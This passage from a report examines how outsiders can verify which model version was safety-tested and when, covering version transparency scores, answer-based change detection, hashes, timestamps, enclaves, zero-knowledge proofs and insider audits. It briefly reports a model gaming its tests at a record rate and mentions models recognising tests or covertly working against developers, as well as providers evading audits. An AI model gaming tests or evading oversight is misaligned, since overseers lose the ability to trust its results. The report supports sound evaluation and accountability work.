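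| UK AISI and Apollo Research tested it before deployment | Company only | The dates, and whether "deployment" means the preview or the public release |
| Outside evaluators repeated their tests on the August version | Unknown | Any account of such tests |

The public record shows when the model was publicly released and when the first reports were published, which are two of the seven dates that matter. For a third, the end of METR's tests, it gives only a latest possible date. It doesn't show when OpenAI finalized the version, when anyone began testing, when OpenAI's leaders decided to launch, or when staff first used the model.

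The order of events is also less clear for OpenAI's own work. OpenAI claims in its general release post that its "most extensive evaluation period yet" came before general availability. But it had said in the preview post that it would continue testing during the preview, so part of that period probably came after the partners had the model. Outsiders cannot check whether the period was the most extensive without dates for this release and earlier ones. The contents list of OpenAI's full card includes outside evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research, which could have taken place before or during the preview.

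Early testing also doesn't guarantee a clear result. METR began its usual measurement of the length of tasks the model could complete, but Enterprise DNA reports that METR found the model gaming its tests at the highest rate ever recorded.

Public records are weakest on which version of a model was tested. METR had access to what it calls the final checkpoint, but it used the model through an API, so it presumably relied on OpenAI's word that the checkpoint was final. In August, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna under the same names and published an assessment of them. A customer who looks up METR's June report in September will therefore find results for an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

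For the August results, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which it says cover most use, and the capability tests at the highest. Neither set of results exactly describes the model at the settings in between.

### Tests on earlier checkpoints

The Decoder reported that a former OpenAI employee criticised the company's tests on unfinished checkpoints, and that OpenAI replied that these were nearly identical to the final models. "Nearly identical" could mean that the two versions have similar weights, get similar scores, or behave alike in the situations that matter for safety. A small difference in weights can still lead to different behaviour.

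Developers can't assume that late training affects only the behaviour they meant to change. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, trained a version of Meta's open Llama 3 model on 1,000 examples of computer code. After 42 training steps, a statistical test could detect the change more than half the time from the way the model continued unrelated Wikipedia articles. A change in wording is enough to trigger the test, so the result doesn't show that the model became more dangerous.

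OpenAI could have supported its reply by running the most important tests on both checkpoints and publishing the results. If each checkpoint refused 190 of 200 dangerous requests, that would be good evidence that refusals had not changed much. Deception and hacking ability would need their own comparisons. Without such results, the reply counts only as a company statement.

### The Silent Updates study

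*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) is the most thorough check of whether outsiders can link the tested version of a model to the released one. It defines a "silent update" as a change that materially affects what users experience and that the company doesn't publicly disclose. A new safety filter or a different system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) can count, even if the model's weights stay the same.

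Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety reports and versions. Most questions are worth one point and some are worth up to three, for a maximum of 37. They also scored seven hosts, companies that serve other developers' models, on four extra questions.

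One of the two researchers did the scoring, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The evidence consists of more than 270 entries, each with a source, a date and a quotation, and includes archived pages from up to a year earlier. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers went back and looked for a counterexample. The other researcher then checked whether the evidence supported the scores.

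The average was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI got the most points, with 23, and Meta the fewest, with 8. Cohere's percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere.

| What the company provides | Companies out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
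| A documented way to keep using one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of which snapshot each general model name points to | 2 |
| The exact snapshot used in the safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| A way to match the model being served to its evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies publish real safety results, but a name such as "GPT-5" describes a product whose contents can change, so the name alone doesn't identify which version was tested. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. The version behind a chatbot is even harder to identify, because none of the seven companies that run both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

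OpenAI documented GPT-5 thoroughly, but an outsider still can't confirm which snapshot produced its published safety scores. The system card gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without specifying a snapshot for either. API customers can choose the snapshot "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and because it is dated on launch day, an auditor could reasonably guess that it is one of the models in the card. OpenAI's usage policies don't help, because they cover the whole service rather than particular versions.

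Anthropic is the partial exception because it gives recent models fixed names and states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But as with Opus 4.6, some results for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards, so not every score describes the released model.

The zero in the last row depends partly on a strict reading of Abraham and Bucknall's definition. As written, the definition requires only that an outsider can trace an API answer to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it. Anthropic's fixed names come close to allowing this, so the company might deserve some credit on a looser reading. The researchers withhold the point because customers must still trust that Anthropic is serving the same weights, system prompt and filters it tested.

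Terms of service can also discourage outsiders from checking. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to build or support competing products, which the researchers think could plausibly cover benchmarking. "Six of nine restrict benchmarking" is therefore accurate only if rules that might apply are counted. In 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a rule, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university or a nonprofit.

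The same model can differ from one host to another. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI models by default. Hosts may also round the numbers in a model's weights to save computing power, which can change the model's answers. Together AI was the only host to disclose how far it had taken this rounding, called quantization.

Another host, Replicate, comes closest to solving the version problem. It identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash during a test and request that exact version later. The evaluator still has to trust Replicate to run the requested version, but a hash is much better than a product name that can later point to a different model. Replicate's system also shows that fixed version records are practical in a commercial service.

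Abraham and Bucknall propose that a large change in a model's abilities should require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in its behaviour should require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter should require a public log entry. They also want legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest. Their thresholds are only illustrations, and a company could keep its model's behaviour steady on the chosen tests while that behaviour changed elsewhere.

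The study has several limits. Only one person scored the companies. Meta restricted access to its API for part of the period. The researchers report both three and four as the number of companies that document behaviour changes. Many of the documents date from May 2026 or earlier, so the scores don't cover GPT-5.6. A low score means outsiders can't see a company's records, which may still be excellent.

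### Detecting a change by repeating questions

Without the company's help, an outsider can check whether a model has changed by asking it the same questions at two different times and comparing the answers. A model's answers are partly random, so two can differ even if the model hasn't changed. The outsider therefore has to compare many answers to each question.

Gao and colleagues turned this into a formal test. In their main experiments they used 25 prompts, each the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from each of two sources. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token. They then calculated a distance between the two samples:

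D = S₁ + S₂ − 2S₁₂

Here S₁ and S₂ are the average similarities within each sample, and S₁₂ is the average similarity between answers from different samples. If both samples come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To check whether a value of D is too large to be chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate D. The tester repeats this a thousand times to estimate how often chance alone produces a distance that large.

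With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a changed model 77.4% of the time in the median case. The changes included quantization (rounding the model's weights) and watermarking (adding a hidden statistical pattern to its text). The test was much worse at detecting one mild form of quantization. It almost always detected a switch to a completely different model, but it missed a switch between two closely related Llama models about a quarter of the time.

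Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024, using the weights Meta had released as the reference. Eleven of the services differed from the reference, and each audit cost less than $1. They used a stricter threshold here, which would be expected to produce fewer than one false alarm if all 31 services matched the reference. One company's version of Llama 3 differed from the original about as much as a different developer's model would have.

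Newer methods are cheaper to run. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Small shifts in the average probabilities reveal a change to the model, even one caused by a single step of extra training. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter provided these probabilities.

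*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model using only its replies. The researchers look for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words. A tiny change to the model can make one of those words stop appearing.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, describe a test to catch resellers that charge for one model and supply another. They ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Suppose it picks 7 in 40 of 50 tries in June but only 25 of 50 in August. If the model had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Their full test combines five such questions, and they tried it on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

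| What the tester compares | Accuracy | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of about 250 longer answers | Detects 77.4% of changes in the median case, with 5% false alarms | Under $1 per audit |
| Probabilities of the first token | AUC of 0.915 on mostly small changes | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| First words on evenly balanced prompts | AUC of 0.9 on mostly small changes | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
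| Choices from short lists, 250 answers | Over 99.5% correct for the four models studied in detail | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit, plus up to $0.96 once for the reference |

AUC is the chance that the method gives a changed model a higher suspicion score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last row looks the most accurate mainly because it covers the easiest task, telling completely different models apart. It doesn't show how well the method would detect a week of late safety training.

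Anyone who tests repeatedly also has to allow for false alarms. A daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 18 a year even if the model never changed. At 0.1%, it would produce about one every three years but miss more real changes.

These methods have found apparent changes in commercial services. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none in OpenAI's 19 services. They set a high threshold, so OpenAI may have made smaller changes that they didn't count. When they asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. In the 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log about redirecting customers from one Mistral model to a completely different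 one. That match is the best evidence that the method finds real changes in commercial services.

### What repeated questions can't show

A detected change is a reason to ask the company questions, but it doesn't prove that the company replaced the model. New hardware or software can also change a model's answers. Miao and colleagues found that changing a model's settings alone sometimes made it fail their test. Even if the weights have changed, the new version may be safer.

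Matching answers don't prove that nothing has changed, either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test by Gao and colleagues to three unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" answered maths and science questions differently from the official model. But the paper warns against treating a pass as a certificate, because the test covers only the answers in the sample. A model could continue Wikipedia passages the same way as before and still have become more willing to help with a weapon.

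*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could also cheat by recognising unusual test questions and sending only those to the model it claims to serve. Questions that resemble ordinary use are harder to spot but usually cost more. Access rules can also raise the cost. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring answers of at least 16 tokens from some models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token checks, the cheapest kind, on that platform. There is no evidence that it did so to prevent such checks.

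Disputes about testing are hard to settle mainly because the public can't query a model before its release. An outsider who starts on launch day can detect later changes but can't compare the released model with the one that METR or SecureBio tested. Evaluators such as METR could make that comparison by saving a few hundred answers to fixed questions during their access window and asking the same questions again on launch day. By the estimates above, this would take almost none of a one-week window. If the answers differed, METR would have good reason to ask what had changed. The comparison would be fair only if the system prompt, filters and settings were the same both times, and METR might need OpenAI's permission to publish it.

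Saved answers can show that an evaluator had access to a model that behaved in a certain way, but not that the evaluator ran any particular safety test. A model tested for a month before launch would give the same answers as the same model released untested. Saved answers also can't show when the evaluator had access, unless there is some reason to trust the date on the file.

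## Proving the order of events with hashes, timestamps and sealed test runs

The date on a file is convincing only if someone other than its owner vouched for it at the time. A few standard cryptographic tools let a developer get its records dated this way without showing anyone the model. Together, these records can prove that a test run took place between two dates. Proving that a particular model gave the answers is much harder, and the methods are still slow and experimental for the largest models.

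### Filing a version without revealing it

The developer starts by hashing the model's weights. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and finding two different files with the same hash would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make. A developer that files a hash on 1 March therefore can't later produce a different model that matches it.

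Before hashing the weights W, the developer adds a long secret random number r. It then publishes only the result:

C = H(r, W)

where H is the hash function. Cryptographers call C a commitment. To open it, the developer gives r and W to somebody it trusts, such as an evaluator, who recomputes C and compares the two. Without r in the formula, anybody who had obtained a copy of the model could hash it and confirm that it was the filed version. The random number matters even more for short records. If a developer filed the plain hash of a test score, anyone could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

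The hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt or safety filters, so a careful developer would hash those separately and commit to the complete list of hashes.

If the developer deletes the weights or loses r, nobody can open the commitment to show which model it filed. *Safety cases we can check together*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests leaving an identical copy of the deployed system in escrow and fixing in advance when it will become public, such as when public models already pose at least as much of every risk. Outsiders could then check the hash and the test transcripts, though perhaps years after the release.

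### Four dates in an invented example

A developer can get a trusted timestamp under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The developer sends C to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the two together and returns the result. The authority never sees the model. Anyone can check the signature later to confirm that C existed at that time, but the developer could have made the model months earlier.

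A timestamp shows only the latest date a record could have been made. To establish an earliest date, the developer needs something that nobody could have known before then. Some organisations publish random values on a fixed schedule for such uses. The US standards institute NIST, for example, designed its service to issue a signed value every minute. If the parties agree beforehand on a rule for using it, such a value can determine which questions the model is asked.

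| Date | What happens | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 March | The developer files C | The version existed by 1 March |
| 3 March | A public random value appears and selects the questions | The run on those questions began no earlier than 3 March |
| 24 March | The developer files a hash of the complete transcripts | The run had ended by 24 March |
| 31 March | The public gets the model | The run ended at least a week before release |

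An evaluator who later receives the transcripts can hash them, compare the hash with the one filed on 24 March, and check that the questions are the ones the random value selected. If both checks pass, the run must have taken place between 3 and 24 March. The evaluator still needs ordinary evidence, such as developers' logs, to establish the release date.

The random value works only if the developer couldn't have prepared all the possible answers. If the value selects 200 questions from a bank of 1,000, a developer that already had the bank could run all 1,000 in February and file the 200 it needed in March. An independent evaluator can prevent this by keeping the bank secret until 3 March. The evaluator should file a hash of the bank first, so that it can't change the questions afterwards.

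Alternatively, the random value could change the questions themselves, for instance by setting the quantities in a chemistry problem. Pasting the value into every prompt would be simpler, but a string of random characters could help the model recognise that it was being tested.

### Why 21 days may contain one day of work

The four dates limit when the run happened, but they give only a maximum for how long it took. The developer could have done everything on the afternoon of 23 March. An outsider can still use the maximum to disprove an exaggerated claim. The period from 3 to 24 March 2027 includes 16 business days, counting both ends, so a developer with these records couldn't claim that this run alone took the 20 business days that the EU's code gives as an example.

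Regular filings are better evidence of effort. Suppose a new random value selects a small batch of questions each day from 3 March, and the developer must file that day's transcripts before the next value appears. By 24 March, the developer will have made 21 filings. It can't do all the work on 23 March, because the answers to the first batch were due on 4 March. If each filing also includes the hash of the previous one, the developer can't later remove a day with bad results without breaking the chain of hashes.

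An automated batch might still take only ten minutes a day. To show that people were working too, testers could file a hash of their daily notes, including failed runs, software faults and new prompts they tried. A dishonest developer could invent such notes, but it would have to do so every day without knowing how later tests would turn out. METR kept notes of roughly this kind when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If it had filed a hash of each entry on the day it was written, readers wouldn't have to rely on METR's word for the dates.

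### Public logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A timestamping authority could backdate a record, or someone could steal its signing key. A public log that can only be added to makes false timestamps much easier to catch. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Engineers at Google developed it after attackers obtained false certificates for well-known sites in 2011. Chrome and Safari now reject public certificates that come without evidence of logging, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

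The log organises its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure in which a single hash depends on every entry. With four entries, the log first hashes each one to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then hashes them in pairs and hashes the two results together:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the log supplies only h₄ and h₁₂. A checker hashes entry 3, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂, and compares the answer with the published root. If someone had altered entry 3, the roots wouldn't match.

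A log of four entries needs two extra hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a log of about a million entries needs only 20. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 640 bytes.

The log's operator regularly signs and publishes the log's root and number of entries. Suppose a developer persuades the operator in April to add a filing dated 1 March. If the operator adds it at the end, it will come after entries from April, which reveals that the date is false. If the operator inserts it among the March entries, every later root changes and no longer matches the roots that observers saved. An honest operator can prove that the log has only grown by supplying another short list of hashes, called a consistency proof, which shows that an old root covers the first part of the current tree.

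A dishonest log operator could also show a regulator one history and the public another. Each history would look consistent on its own, but the operator has to sign a root for each, and two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove cheating. The regulator and the public can discover this by comparing the roots they received. Some operators also ask independent witnesses to countersign each root. All these checks require somebody to save old roots and compare them, so a log that nobody monitors is little better than a single timestamping authority.

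Public filings could also reveal a company's plans, since a rival that sees a sudden increase in filings may guess that a launch is near. A developer could hide the pattern at very little cost by filing something every day, whether or not it had a new model.

### Running the test on a secure processor

The filings so far don't prove that the answers came from the model whose hash was filed. A developer could file the hash of one model on 1 March, test a better-behaved one, and file those transcripts on 24 March. The simplest fix would be to give the evaluator the weights so that it could recompute C and run the test itself. Developers rarely do that because the weights are their most valuable secret.

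*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) runs the test inside a secure enclave, an encrypted area of a computer that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. The enclave starts from a published program, and the hardware signs a statement identifying the program it is running. Once both sides have checked that statement, the developer uploads its encrypted model and the evaluator uploads its encrypted test. Neither sees the other's files. The enclave runs the test, and the hardware signs a second statement, recorded in a public log, that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the result.

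In the invented example, the enclave could recompute C from r and the weights to confirm that it was running the version from 1 March. It could also use the public random value to choose the questions. The signed result would then provide the missing evidence that this version was tested on those questions, provided that the hardware was secure.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give a headline figure of 21.7 times, but their table shows that this compares an ordinary processor with a GPU and leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. They expect an overhead of perhaps 5 times on GPUs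 that support enclaves.

Compression also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test, from 58.9% uncompressed on the GPU to 51.4% compressed in the enclave. The system can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two are equally safe. A test of the compressed copy could miss an ability that the full model has.

Users of this method have to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which result to believe. That makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because an attacker needs to break only one of the systems to steal the model. Schnabl and colleagues also cite several known attacks on enclaves. These matter more if the test runs in the developer's own data centre, because the developer has a motive to cheat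 and physical control of the machine.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, adds that attestation depends on particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A developer that serves its models on those chips couldn't use this method for the system its customers use. Charnock and colleagues also note that all parties to a secure enclave still have to be online at the same time, which makes scheduling harder in a one-week window.

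### Proving the answers with mathematics alone

A zero-knowledge proof can show others that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker. Here the weights are secret, while the commitment, the questions and the answers can be public.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system, built for test results. The software translates a model into a long list of simple equations. For each question, the developer proves that an answer satisfies those equations for weights with a given hash. The developer can then publish all the proofs, or combine them into one proof of the final score and keep the answers private.

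In 2024, generating these proofs was far too slow for useful language models. The largest language model South and colleagues tried, a version of nanoGPT, had 250,000 parameters. One proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) and required a 219-gigabyte key. Language models need a separate proof for every token they write, so proving a 1,000-token answer would have taken about 32 days on one machine. Checking each proof took under three seconds.

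The developer doesn't have to finish the proofs before release. South and colleagues point out that it can give the answers immediately and prove them later. In the example, the filings of 1 and 24 March fix the model and the answers. If the developer proves in May that this model gave those answers to questions chosen on 3 March, the run must have taken place in March. Slow proofs therefore needn't shorten the testing period. But until the proofs are finished, people deciding on the release have only the developer's word about which model it tested.

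*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to training. A developer commits to its training data and final weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. It can later prove its answers to an auditor's questions about either, such as whether the data included a copyrighted work. Audits cost from $10 for a simple recommendation system and from $108 for an image classifier.

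Their system reveals the model's architecture but not its weights, and it doesn't detect harmful material planted in the training data. One version also relies on secret numbers from a setup ceremony with more than 75 participants, at least one of whom must have been honest. Another version needs no ceremony.

### Proofs for large models in 2026

Since then, researchers have extended these proofs to much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method commits to a record of the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, but its proof covers only the values along one path through the network. The proof also reveals the weights on that path, which a company with a secret model may not accept.

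In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, which produces zero-knowledge proofs for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one GPU. The model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, which reduces the work. The developer first spends about 39 minutes making a fingerprint of the weights, which it can use for roughly 16 million requests. In the invented example, the developer would file this fingerprint on 1 March alongside the ordinary hash.

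That is fast enough for a short multiple-choice test. If each of the 322 questions in SecureBio's virology benchmark took up 1,024 tokens, the most FlashProve can handle, one GPU could prove all the answers in about 50 minutes. The model would have to answer without writing out its reasoning, because a FlashProve proof normally checks a single token, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Agent tests like UK AISI's, which allowed GPT-5.5 tens of millions of tokens per attempt, are too long for FlashProve.

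Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, proves whole answers instead, including any random choices the model makes. His system, Sable, also handles answers of up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs don't keep the weights secret, and he estimates that an attacker could reconstruct a closed model after about 20,000 proofs. He therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public, though outsiders need proofs least for those models.

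| System | Largest model tested | Speed or cost | What it requires people to trust or accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | 8 billion parameters, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens | Trust in the hardware's maker |
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters for a language model | 46 minutes per token | A very small model |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024 | An image classifier | From $108 per audit | A visible architecture |
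| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use | Short texts and a modified model |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds, or 6.4 cents, for 4,096 tokens | Weights that gradually leak, and a modified model |

The last two systems prove the answers of a version of the model that works in whole numbers, not the version companies normally serve. Ordinary models calculate with decimal fractions, and the rounding can vary slightly between machines, but a proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that an answer from the ordinary version could differ from the one FlashProve proves.

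These differences can affect behaviour. Solberg gave 1,319 school maths problems to the ordinary version of one 32-billion-parameter model and to its whole-number version. The ordinary version began 92 answers in a conversational, step-by-step style, and the whole-number version began 527 that way. Its accuracy was only 1.7 points lower. A safety tester couldn't assume that refusals or deception would stay the same after such a large change in style. A developer relying on such a proof would have to serve the whole-number version or test both.

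Song tries to avoid the problem by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation and allowing for small rounding errors. Under the default settings, however, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and therefore more computation. Song has also demonstrated the method mainly on small models, and the longest complete run used one with 0.6 billion parameters, so the method is promising but not yet a working alternative to FlashProve.

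### Whether anyone uses this

No major developer appears to publish dated commitments and sealed test runs for its models. Citing TechCrunch, UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces a research paper on secure hardware, but its stated aim is to protect weights and users' data, not to show when testing happened.

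Hashing and timestamping take little time or money, so the high cost of proofs doesn't explain why companies skip them. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 2 terabytes, which a server could read and hash in about 17 minutes at 2 gigabytes a second. A timestamp costs almost nothing, and an outside evaluator could start filing hashes of its transcripts now if its contract allowed it. The hosting company Replicate already identifies the versions it serves by hash. For developers, the main drawback is probably that exact dates would make it harder to describe a short or late test in flattering terms.

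### How a company could still mislead

Even perfect records can mislead, because a developer could file 20 versions, test them all and reveal only the one that did best. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 88%. The developer could also file the same weights 20 times with different secret numbers, if each filing led to a new set of questions. To prevent this, the developer needs to file under its own name in a public log, number every filing, and later account for all of them. It should also say which version it plans to release before the random value appears.

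The developer might also keep training the model after the test. If it files the hash of the released version at launch, anyone can see that this hash differs from the tested version's, but not whether the change was important. The developer could repeat the most important tests and, in principle, also prove what the extra training consisted of. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs that a language model resulted from a declared training method and committed data. Such a proof could show that the last week of training used only a particular set of refusal examples, but not that those examples had no side effects.

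A filed hash also doesn't show which model customers are using. Abraham and Bucknall found this gap at every developer they studied. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge the company to prove that a particular answer came from the tested version. If a company secretly uses another model for 5% of requests and can't predict which answers people will challenge, 60 random challenges have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic proposes for FlashProve is to let outside evaluators confirm that the model they test is the one offered to the public.

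Timestamps can prove when a test was run, but they don't show whether it was a good one. The questions may have been too easy, or the tester may have made little effort to draw out the model's abilities. To let others check this, the developer and evaluator would need to file the questions, scoring rules and planned prompts before the run, and let independent experts see them afterwards. The experts could then judge the quality of the test, and the filings would show whether anyone had lowered the pass mark after seeing the results.

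Secret use before the test is the hardest problem. The filing of 1 March shows that the model existed by then, but employees could have been using it since January. annawang's rule about filing hashes before internal use has the same weakness.

A public random value could help a little by establishing the earliest date a model could have been finished. In the system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, random values can set the order in which a model sees its training data, so that the developer can't choose a convenient order. If the data order in the final stage of training depended on a value published on 20 February, and the developer proved that it had followed that order, the finished version couldn't have existed before then. But employees could have been using an almost equally capable checkpoint from 19 February. To find out, somebody would have to examine the company's access records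 and talk to its staff.

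## Auditors with access to company records and staff

An auditor who can read a company's records and question its staff can establish dates that outsiders usually can't, including when the company first used a model internally, when each test started and ended, and when the people approving the launch saw the results. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but neither appears to have commissioned a check of its test dates.

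### The records to ask for

| Record | What it can date | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version registry | When the company saved each version, and which earlier version it came from | Staff may have copied a version outside the registry |
| Training logs | When training of a version stopped | They may omit a late adjustment by another team |
| Serving logs | The first request from staff, and the first from the public | A trial by one team can look like company-wide use |
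| Evaluation job logs | The start and end of each automated test, and the version tested | Somebody may have deleted failed runs |
| Release approvals | Who approved the launch, when, and on what evidence | Leaders may have decided days before they signed |
| Messages and calendars | When people received the results and discussed them | Important conversations may have happened in person |

The best evidence is usually a document that existed before the audit, because nobody wrote it to satisfy the auditor. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and spoken answers from key employees. Employees can explain a strange log entry in an interview, but few people remember exact dates months later.

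The auditor should ask for complete logs instead of a summary, and compare them with records that another organisation holds, such as a cloud provider's bills. If the company filed hashes of its logs at the time, the auditor can also check whether anyone has changed the logs since.

### Tracing one model

Suppose a company says it finished testing a model before releasing it on 27 May 2027. In this invented case, an auditor could check the claim in five steps:

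1. Take the hash of the released weights and find it in the version registry. The company saved this version, C, on 18 May, after further training of an earlier version, B.
2. Search the serving logs for both versions. Staff began using B for practical work on 5 May.
3. Search the evaluation logs for both hashes. Tests of B ran from 6 to 15 May. The company repeated the most important ones on C from 19 May, and the last, a hacking test, ended on 24 May.
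4. Find the release approval. The launch committee approved C on 21 May, in a document that describes testing as complete.
5. Read the messages and calendars for those weeks. The testers sent the hacking result to one committee member on 24 May, and the committee didn't meet again.

The company's public claim is true, since every test ended at least three days before release. But the hacking result arrived three days after the decision, the approval document was wrong, and staff had used B before anyone tested it. An outsider reading the system card would probably have found nothing wrong.

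The contradiction between the approval and the job log doesn't prove that anyone lied, because the committee may have agreed out loud that a bad hacking result would stop the launch. To find out, the auditor should question the members separately before showing them the log.

Auditors can also look for other contradictions, such as an approval that cites a score no logged run produced, or a computing bill much larger than the listed tests would explain. Some apparent contradictions are only differences in time zone. A test that ends at 6 p.m. on 20 May in California is recorded as ending on 21 May in a log that uses Coordinated Universal Time.

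### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first round of embedded evaluations, according to thezvi, who quotes the terms at length.

| Organisation | What it examines | Possible use for questions of timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Evidence from internal use, including flagged behaviour |
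| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | A planned study of how results affect release decisions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Probably little |

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce will spend six weeks on its first assessment and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions. This is the closest the pilot comes to checking whether results arrive in time to affect those decisions.

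METR will set its own priorities within the training run it examines, but OpenAI acknowledges that this review is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two organisations agree on the scope.

Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may also withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. A limit on periods would seriously hinder an audit of timing. If the agreed period in the invented case began on 10 May, the auditor would not see that staff had started using the model on 5 May.

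Apollo will publish two reports that include its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how this affects what readers can judge.

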